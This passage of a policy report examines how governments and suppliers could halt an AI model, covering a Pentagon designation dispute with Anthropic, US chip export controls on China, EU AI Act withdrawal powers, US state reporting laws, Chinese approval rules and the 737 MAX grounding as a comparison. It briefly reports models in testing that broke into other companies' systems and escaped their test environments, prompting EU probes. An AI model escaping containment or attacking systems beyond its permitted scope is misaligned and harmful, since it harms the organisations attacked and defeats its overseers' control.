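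The D.C. Circuit's reading makes this power easier to use against safeguards. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation regardless of motive, many ordinary safety measures could meet this part of the definition. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, and the designation would apply only to government purchases. But a developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon now has a commercial reason to train its models to refuse fewer requests, or at least to let officials turn the refusals off.

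Anthropic refused to drop either limit, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The Pentagon could replace its supplier, but not quickly. According to Semafor, an analyst quoted by Bloomberg expected the removal of Claude to be "painful". The department gave itself six months and expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during that time, despite the designation.

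Anthropic was able to refuse partly because the lawful version of the threat was bearable. It estimated that the full set of measures, including the ban on contractors, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a serious loss but one that a company with its revenue could survive. Losing its compute providers would have eliminated almost all of its revenue. A smaller developer, with one cloud provider and no money for two lawsuits, might have accepted the Pentagon's terms before any court could rule.

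Other developers may have changed their terms without anyone noticing. A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" from the outset gives the Pentagon no reason to designate it, so there is no dispute to bring to court. Lin observed that a public example works by deterring third parties, in this case probably other AI companies and defence contractors. In a brief to her court, thirty-eight people working on AI said the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. The brief is evidence of fear, but not of how many limits on use other companies have quietly dropped.

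## Chip export controls as a test of cutting off supply

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted Chinese developers' access to the most advanced AI chips. This is the largest attempt so far to withhold compute from AI developers, and it targets a part of the supply chain with few alternatives. It has also lasted much longer than Hegseth's demand that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic, which ended too soon to show what happens when AI developers lose their compute.

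The controls serve national security and were not designed with unsafe models in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its early rules were meant to keep China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The rules restrict customers mainly by where they are headquartered, regardless of how safe their models are. Four years of controls can therefore show how well a government can deny compute to determined buyers, but not whether it could halt a particular model.

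### Four years of tightening and loosening

Washington has changed the rules repeatedly, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and its ability to make them |
| October 2023 | Extended the rules to chips sent to other countries for companies based in China |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory |
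| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies by data centres abroad |

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and weaken its chip industry. Delaying Chinese developers is a more modest goal than stopping them, and it is a fair standard for judging the controls.

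The biggest reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 is roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

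Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China, mostly because the Chinese government discouraged purchases. In January, Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). By May, the US government had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the firms had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

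In July, Kessler, the Bureau's head, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

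Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. According to Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because even if the whole $2.4 billion had paid for those chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of their usual price. Intermediaries may have bought most of them elsewhere, or the Reuters figure may be too high.

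For much of 2026, then, Chinese developers were short of H200s largely because their own government kept the chips out. The year is therefore a poor test of the American controls, at least for that chip. It also shows that control of a chokepoint can pass to the importing country, which may choose to cut itself off from a foreign supplier it depends on.

### Closing the rental market

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that export rules did not cover rented computing power.

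Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

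The limit is very low for training. The 90-day run on 60,000 H100s that Heim and colleagues described would take almost 20 years on 750.

Serving a model is easier to spread across data centres than training one. If one copy of a model needs 30 chips, 750 chips can run 25 copies. The rule adds up capacity only across "linked" data centres, which share resources or workloads, so a developer could perhaps rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unlinked data centres. This gap may matter little to the Bureau of Industry and Security, because its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the aim as hindering companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models.

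The rule also applies to chips that Nvidia sold long ago. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts to use them for Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

The US government cannot switch these chips off, so it threatens to withhold the operator's next delivery. Heim and colleagues had considered a similar use of chip sales in 2024. The threat gives a data centre a strong reason to obey if it hopes to keep buying from Nvidia, but much less reason if it expects to close or switch to Chinese chips.

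The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau claims that the 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. This claim surprised many companies that had relied on the earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it lacked the power to prohibit them. A data centre that loses a large Chinese customer might therefore challenge the rule in court.

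*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to go further by attaching three bills to the annual defence bill. The bills, which were not yet law, would ban sales to China of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, require location or inventory tracking for exported AI chips, and restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. One of them also covers rented compute.

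Nvidia, a supplier with a near-monopoly, had opposed several of these measures. Senator Jim Banks said it had spent $5 million lobbying against one of his earlier bills. On 30 November it announced that it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use its tracking software. By then its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a former executive of a customer suspected of smuggling, and new restrictions looked likely. Nvidia thus became willing to help enforce the controls only once resisting them had become harmful to the company.

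### What happened to Chinese developers

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited the service it could offer for its V4 model. This is direct evidence that a chip shortage can limit access to a finished model. But Anthropic also says it is short of compute, and no export control keeps it from buying Nvidia's chips. A shortage in China may therefore be partly due to worldwide demand rather than export controls.

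Chinese developers also have reasons to misstate how many chips they have. A company can blame slow service on a shortage, and one that uses banned chips would want to hide them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, as Singh reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. His claim comes from a social media post, and the companies could have rented the chips legally under the rules as most lawyers then understood them.

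Measured performance gives another view. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the leaders on cybersecurity tasks. Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls, for several reasons:

- Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones. Many leading open models are Chinese, but some are not, and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed.
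- The institute tested two models in one field, and a developer can be further behind in some skills than in others.
- Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. American developers also have more money, and might have led anyway.
- Distillation from a competitor's model can shorten the gap without any more chips.
- The figures describe developers who could still rent or smuggle chips, so they cannot tell us what a complete denial would do.

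A large difference in compute can amount to a lag of only a few months, so a short lag does not necessarily mean that export controls have failed. Suppose that the leading developers triple their compute each year, and that better methods make each unit of compute three times as productive. Their effective compute then grows ninefold a year, or threefold every six months. A follower that grows at the same pace with a third as many chips is therefore always six months behind, and one with half as many is about four months behind.

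With these invented growth rates, a four-month lag would correspond to having half of the leaders' compute, and a seven-month lag to having a little over a quarter. The controls could have caused a disadvantage of that size, but so could a smaller budget.

Whatever its cause, the lag limits what halting an American model could achieve. If a regulator withdrew a closed model because of a dangerous ability, an open model might reach a similar level of general capability about four months later. Those months could still be valuable for repairing software or preparing other defences.

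### Ways round the denial

*Stockpiles.* Chips that a company bought before a rule took effect keep working afterwards. If Reuters' figure is right, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could fill ten clusters the size of the one in Heim and colleagues' example, but mainland developers can make little use of them until Beijing lets them in. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, enough to complete the training run in that example in about 18 months. Chinese companies also tried to secure overseas rental capacity before the November rule, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). They may have gained only a few months, because the rule also covers existing contracts.

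*Smuggling.* On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but maintained that the company had obeyed the law (The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*). The largest suspected channel is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies sending any to China. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, it bought at most 120,000 chips, and many of them may be where Megaspeed says they are. The figure is an upper limit for one company, not an estimate of the whole trade.

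*Rented capacity abroad.* The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the November rule cut off all of this access, China's remaining supply would have to grow by a third to make up for the loss at the end of 2026, or by half at the end of 2027. The loss would probably most affect the developers with the most advanced models, since they have the most to gain from chips they cannot buy at home.

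*Domestic chips.* James reported in August that Chinese-made chips were taking over the home market. Their market share is a poor measure of how much computing they provide, because it rises automatically when foreign chips cannot enter. If a quarter of China's compute is rented abroad, as estimated, domestic chips can supply at most three-quarters of the total, and probably less, since that three-quarters also includes older Nvidia chips and smuggled ones. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines also limit domestic production.

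Developers with few chips have a strong reason to get more out of each one. No good estimate exists of how much of their progress in efficiency comes from export controls, since companies with plenty of chips also want to save money. Efficient methods help a follower reach a given level of ability sooner. But if the follower publishes them, competitors with more chips can use them too, and the follower may remain just as far behind.

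These routes also affect one another. A Chinese company that can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less reason to buy from Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, so closing the rental market may give Huawei new customers. Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on rentals for much the same reason.

### Slower developers or faster substitutes

Supporters of the controls believe they slow Chinese developers and force them to ration their services. Critics believe the controls mainly help China build its own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued this. In an interview quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he called the restrictions a mistake that is "hard to unwind". He had a commercial interest, but so would almost anyone who knows the chip market well.

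If the controls slow Chinese AI developers, we would expect these companies to seek foreign chips wherever they can, limit access to their best models, and fall further behind as training needs more compute. If the controls mainly lead them to switch to Chinese chips, they should lose interest in foreign ones, and each new restriction should have less effect than the last.

The companies' behaviour fits the first reading better. They rented so much capacity abroad that it became a sizeable part of China's total, and they hurried to secure more before the November rule. They would hardly have done this if domestic chips had been as good. DeepSeek's limited service for V4 also supports this reading, although American companies are short of compute too.

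The Chinese government's behaviour fits the second. It restricted imports of H200 chips that Washington was willing to let China buy, which suggests that it values independence enough to accept weaker or fewer chips for a while. But if domestic chips were already adequate, Beijing would not need to keep their competitors out. Its restrictions look more like an investment in future substitutes than proof that China already has adequate ones.

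Both readings can therefore be right over different periods. Cutting off chips may slow a country's developers for several years while giving their government a reason to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, which would weaken the next cutoff. In China, this began without a complete US cutoff. Once Beijing had seen that Washington could cut off chips, even an offer to resume sales did not restore the old dependence. A government that restricted compute to stop an unsafe foreign model would face the same problem, and the threat might work well only once.

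The November rule offers a cleaner test than the H200 sales did, because this time Washington is removing chips that Chinese developers evidently want. If the controls slow these developers, some should raise prices, restrict their services or delay models after the February deadline. If domestic chips can replace the lost ones, the measured lag should stay about the same. The results will be harder to interpret if Washington grants many licences, rental companies hide their customers, or American developers pause training in the meantime.

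## Which laws let an authority halt a model, and whom they bind

Congress designed export controls for goods and technology that go abroad. The European Union, China and several American states have laws about AI itself, but only some of these let an official stop a model. Those that do mostly bind developers or sellers, and hardly any bind the companies that rent out chips.

### The European Commission's power over models

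The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes different authorities responsible for models and systems, with different powers over each. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks competently, and companies can build it into many products. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants.

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the duties on models, which it does through its AI Office. Under *Article 88*, national authorities may ask the Commission to act against a model.

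The power to halt a model is in *Article 93* of the consolidated text that the Commission publishes. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of three things:

- comply with the basic duties of every model provider, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models), if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
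- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission applies the rules to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so they cover OpenAI and Anthropic.

Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can request measures against a systemic risk, but it doesn't attach that condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer would surely argue in court that the most drastic measures cannot have the weakest legal test, so the Commission would be wise to evaluate the model first, even if the text doesn't strictly require it.

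The Commission can also negotiate with the developer through a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The June dispute in the United States ended in a similar exchange, in which Anthropic made promises and the government lifted its controls.

Article 93 lets the Commission make requests, and the penalty for ignoring one is a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

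The Commission's maximum fine, 3% of a year's turnover, equals about eleven days of average sales. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. If a tenth of Anthropic's sales came from the EU, its revenue there would cover the fine in less than four months. A developer could pay the fine and keep selling in Europe, but many businesses would probably stop buying a model that the Commission had asked to have withdrawn, and the Commission could presumably fine the developer again if it kept selling the model.

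A recital of the Act, reprinted by Springlex (2024), gives model providers the procedural rights in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products. These rights can slow the procedure, because a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority decides. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect within hours, and no rule required him to hold a hearing afterwards.

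### Models that are still in testing

The Commission's three strongest measures all concern supply to the EU market. None of them can stop a training run, and it is doubtful whether they can block a first release. The definitions in Article 3 exclude models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. At least on a narrow reading, a developer could therefore train a dangerous model and let its own staff use it without coming under these rules.

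This dispute became practical in summer 2026, because some of the models that broke into other companies' systems were still in testing. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, as the Commission believes happened with Hugging Face.

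The official's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that attacks people's systems harms them whether or not it is on sale. It is weaker as a reading of the law, because breaking into a company in Europe is not obviously the same as supplying a model there. The Commission could make a more cautious argument against developers that already sell other models in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

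If the narrow reading prevails, the Commission must wait until a developer releases a model before it can ask for its withdrawal. This may be tolerable for closed models, because the developer can still take the model offline. If the first release consists of open weights, the request will come too late to recall them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered the security of models, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of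 their training data. The Commission titled the requests "Simple request for information", but it can fine a model provider that fails to answer.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes and whether the escapes had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

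Four months after enforcement began, the Commission had asked questions but had not publicly requested the restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model. Four months is too short to show whether it would do so. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission has a diplomatic reason to hesitate, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

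### Products, resellers and cloud companies

The AI Office has more direct powers over systems than over models. Under Article 75, as amended in July 2026, it alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

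For these systems, the AI Office has the same powers as the national authorities that remove unsafe toys or machines from shops. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lists these powers by reference to the 2019 regulation. The Office can order a company to correct a fault or make the product inoperable. It can also prohibit or restrict sales, and withdraw or recall the product. Before it bans or recalls a system, it must notify the authorities in the countries concerned.

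If a serious risk remains and nothing else works, the Office can give orders to parties other than the developer. It can require the removal of content about the product from a website or app, and if nobody complies, it can require online service providers to restrict access to that site. Internet companies could have to block a chatbot for European users. Such a block wouldn't disconnect the computers that run the model, and it is unclear whether it would affect business software that sends requests to the model directly.

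The Act does not list compute providers as operators. It lists providers, manufacturers, deployers (organisations that use a system in their work), authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Amazon is a provider of its own models, and it may be a distributor when it sells another company's AI system on its marketplace, but renting chips to Anthropic does not make it any of these. If the Commission wanted Claude withdrawn, it would have to address Anthropic, which could then ask Amazon to remove the model from sale, as it did in June.

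The AI Office's power to inspect doesn't fill this gap. Its officials may enter an operator's business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms while the inspection lasts. A data centre that an American developer rents in Ireland may not count as the developer's premises, because somebody else owns it. Even if it did, seals are meant to protect evidence, so they would be a poor basis for a lasting shutdown.

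*Article 25* does extend some duties along the supply chain, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants. A reseller becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

1. puts its own name on the system;
2. modifies the system substantially; or
3. gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the reseller access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers of general-purpose systems will presumably state this, which puts more of the burden on resellers that know less about the model.

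Other suppliers must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information, technical access and assistance they will give. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that this covers suppliers of inputs who are not operators. The wording includes "services", so it may also cover rented computing. If it does, the cloud company would have to help its customer follow the law, but would have no duty or new right to cut the customer off. The agreements could still help pass on news of a fault, which Brown wanted regulators to require. But the July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

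### American laws that require reports

No general federal law requires an American developer to get a licence before releasing a model, which is why the Commerce Department had to use export controls in June. Federal agencies can sometimes act on narrower grounds. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that required the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. The agency's case was that the company had deceived its customers. It would have much weaker grounds for acting against a developer that told the truth about a dangerous model.

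The Commerce Department came closest to a rule for compute providers in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. This was a limited version of the know-your-customer schemes described earlier. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the department limit or cut off access to compute for particular foreign customers, or for customers in particular countries, by restricting or prohibiting their accounts.

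The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that had called for the reports on training. The identity checks also rested on an older order about cyberattacks, so the revocation left part of their legal basis in place. A proposed rule binds nobody, and adopting this one would have done little to halt the best-known models, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American customers.

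California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that rely on reports or audits and don't require official approval of a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as hiding an incident, but the Act doesn't let it keep the developer's model off the market.

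New York came closer to creating a power to block releases. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, the governor negotiated changes that replaced the prohibition with duties much like California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

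California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would also have bound compute providers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check customers who rented enough capacity to train a very powerful model, and to be able to promptly shut down whatever those customers were training or running. Heim and colleagues had proposed much the same role for cloud companies that year. The state laws that passed later put their main duties on developers.

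A reporting law can still contribute to a halt. Amazon's warning in June reached the White House because its chief executive happened to be speaking to officials. A state office that receives incident reports could warn the federal government without depending on such contacts. The federal government could then act only if it had the power to do so and was willing to use it.

The White House accord of September 2026, which leading AI companies signed, is voluntary. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no regulator or court can use it to stop a model. An auditor's report might persuade a company's directors to delay a release, particularly if they would have to explain to shareholders why they ignored it, but they would remain legally free to go ahead. The accord's main value may be that several competitors accepted the same checks, which makes each a little less worried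 about falling behind.

### Approval and suspension in China

China controls public AI services before they launch. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this works much like an approval, since a company cannot safely launch a public chatbot until it has completed both steps.

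Chinese officials have clear legal authority to block the release of a public AI service and to stop it later. They can order a provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. When an unlawful service comes from abroad, the national internet regulator can have other organisations take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

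The grounds are much broader than safety. The Measures require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", so the same procedure serves political censorship. A regulator elsewhere could require a check before release without adopting those grounds, but China's experience is a reason for it to define its own grounds narrowly.

The Measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a developer's internal models. On a narrow reading, the EU's rules don't cover them either. Suspending a chatbot also wouldn't recall any weights that its developer had published.

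### Control through electricity

Governments can also slow AI developers through laws that don't regulate models. In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused approvals for connecting data centres to the electricity grid. The pause affects sites waiting for power. A model already running in a connected data centre keeps running, whether or not it is safe.

A long pause could delay a developer's next large training run, especially if its contracts assume that new capacity will arrive on time. The developer might look for a site in another state, but the wait for a connection there may be long too. Unless the rules distinguish between them, a pause also delays a hospital's data centre as well as an AI developer's. It favours developers that secured their electricity supply early.

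### One model, three countries and a reseller

An invented case shows how these laws would fit together. A developer in California trains a model and keeps the weights private. It serves the model from rented data centres in the United States, Ireland and Japan, which provide 60, 25 and 15 percent of its capacity. It sells its own chatbot worldwide. A German company sells employers a program, under its own name, that screens job applicants by sending requests to the model. Testers then discover that the model is unusually good at breaking into hospital computers.

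| Action | Who receives the order | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission requests withdrawal of the model | Developer | Supply of the model in the EU, including to the German company | Service outside the EU |
| The AI Office bans the chatbot | Developer | The chatbot in the EU | The German program |
| German authorities ban the hiring program | German company | The hiring program in Germany | The chatbot and all other uses of the model |
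| The US government requires an export licence, as in June | Developer | Use by foreigners everywhere, and probably all use | Possibly service to Americans |
| California imposes a penalty for a late report | Developer | Nothing | All services |
| The Irish data centre closes the developer's account | Nobody; the data centre acts itself | A quarter of the developer's capacity | Service from the other two countries |

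The Commission's request is the most useful European measure here because the danger lies in the model. It applies to the EU market wherever the servers are, so the developer could not comply by moving European customers to its American data centre. The German company would receive no order, but its program would stop working unless it could switch to another model. The servers in Ireland could keep serving users in Brazil, who are outside the EU market.

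The German authorities can check systems only after the systems reach the market (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). According to the Commission's page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, they can demand documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. If the program treated older applicants unfairly, banning it would be the right remedy and would not affect the model's other users. But banning the program would achieve almost nothing against a model that helps people attack hospitals.

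Closing the Irish account only reduces the developer's total computing capacity, and users in Europe won't necessarily lose more of it than users elsewhere. So controlling the chips in one country is a poor way to protect its residents from a model, though it may be a good way to slow the developer.

The Japanese government could not use its general AI law of 2025 to halt the model, because that law works mainly through guidance and has no penalties for developers. China could block its own residents' access to the chatbot. Even if the American data centre were in Texas, a pause on grid connections there would not affect the present model, though it might delay a successor.

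Only the US government or the developer itself could realistically stop the model in all three countries at once. The developer could do so within hours, as Anthropic did. If the developer refused and the US government wanted the model to stay on sale, the EU could still press for the model to be removed from the European market. But attackers elsewhere would keep their access and could use the model against hospitals in Europe.

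## Comparisons with other industries

The June order kept Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks, and OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days. Such short stops show little about what happens when an authority bans a major product for more than a year, or when a supplier drops a customer that depends on it. Aviation, telecoms, banking and online hosting have had such cases, and the defence industry has an expensive fighter jet programme that critics have failed to get cancelled.

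Comparisons like these can show that a mechanism has worked somewhere, and under what conditions, but not how often it would work for AI. People remember the cases in which somebody stopped something or failed spectacularly, so the success rate among famous cases isn't a reliable guide. If a regulator once decided not to ground an aircraft because too many jobs depended on it, we would probably never have heard about it.

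Egan and Heim compare compute providers with banks, and in November 2025 politicians and investors argued about whether OpenAI might need a bailout like a bank's. The comparisons with aviation, defence, telecoms and online hosting are our own. For each industry we can ask how many suppliers there were, who could order a halt, what happened when someone tried, and how the industry differs from AI.

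### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in less than five months (PBS, 2020). The second happened on 10 March 2019. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, and other regulators soon followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

Many companies had an interest in keeping the aircraft in service. An investor quoted by Fortune (2020) counted 12,000 Boeing staff on the production line and more than 600 smaller companies in the supply chain. Spirit AeroSystems, a Kansas company, was especially exposed. It made 70 percent of the jet's structure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing supplier lays off 2,800, raising new questions about 737 Max timeline* (2020), and the company said 737 parts provided more than half of its revenue.

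Despite this, regulators acted within days of the second crash. They had let the aircraft fly for more than four months after the first, in October 2018. Concern for the industry may have been part of the reason, but regulators could also have seen a single crash as an isolated accident.

The order grounded the aircraft but did not stop Boeing from building it. Boeing continued production until January 2020 and parked the planes it could not deliver. Spirit also kept making parts, and had 100 sets in storage when it laid off 2,800 workers that month. This was by far the largest cut among the 737's suppliers, according to *Layoffs start rippling through the Boeing 737 Max supply chain* (Catchpole, 2020). The rating agency Moody's then downgraded Spirit's debt, as *The fallout from Boeing's 737 MAX suspension could have a big impact* (Axios, 2020) reported. The suppliers therefore suffered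 most about ten months after the order, when it was too late to argue against issuing it.

Minimum payments could also delay suppliers' losses in AI. But in a very long halt, smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda might end up in Spirit's position, because they have fewer other customers to rely on than Amazon or Google do if Anthropic can no longer pay.

### What the grounding cost

Boeing reported about $20 billion in direct costs, or roughly $1 billion for each month of the grounding. Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing's 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* attributes $8.6 billion of this to compensation for customers and $5 billion to unusual production costs. Boeing delivered 380 airliners in 2019, down from 806 the year before, and went from a profit of $10.5 billion to a loss of $636 million (Boeing, 2020). It lost another $11.9 billion in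 2020, but that figure also reflects the pandemic and a $6.5 billion charge on the 777X, another aircraft.

Boeing's unusual production costs resemble an AI developer's minimum payments for compute, because Boeing had to maintain a factory that was producing far less than normal. Compensation would probably matter less in AI. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by usage and haven't ordered years in advance, so the company would owe them little if it withdrew a model. But these customers could leave much faster than an airline could. Boeing still had orders for more than 5,400 airliners at the end of 2019, and an airline that cancelled would have had to join a long queue at Airbus, the only other large manufacturer.

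Julian di Giovanni of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated the effect on the whole American economy in *Firm-Level Shocks and GDP Growth* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020). His method uses a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a shock to one company changes gross domestic product (GDP) in proportion to that company's sales as a share of GDP.

1. Boeing's sales had averaged 0.47 percent of American GDP since 2007.
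2. Before the grounding, it built about 52 of these aircraft a month. At about $130 million each, a complete stop would cost it roughly $7 billion in sales a month, or $21 billion in a quarter.
3. That was 84 percent of its average quarterly revenue in 2018.
4. Multiplying 0.47 percent by 0.84 gives a loss of about 0.4 percentage points of growth in the first quarter of 2020.

Di Giovanni called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumed that all of Boeing's suppliers were American, which makes the result too high. The pandemic reached the United States within weeks, so nobody could isolate the effect of the production stop to check the forecast.

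The same arithmetic gives a rough cost for a complete stop at Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue corresponds to about $68 billion a year, or around 0.2 percent of an American GDP of roughly $32 trillion. By this measure, the economy would lose about half as much as di Giovanni predicted for Boeing. But a company's sales are a poor measure of the damage when its customers can't quickly replace what it sells. A software firm might pay $10,000 a month for Claude and lose far more than that if its product stopped working. The estimate also leaves out investors' losses.

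### How the aircraft returned

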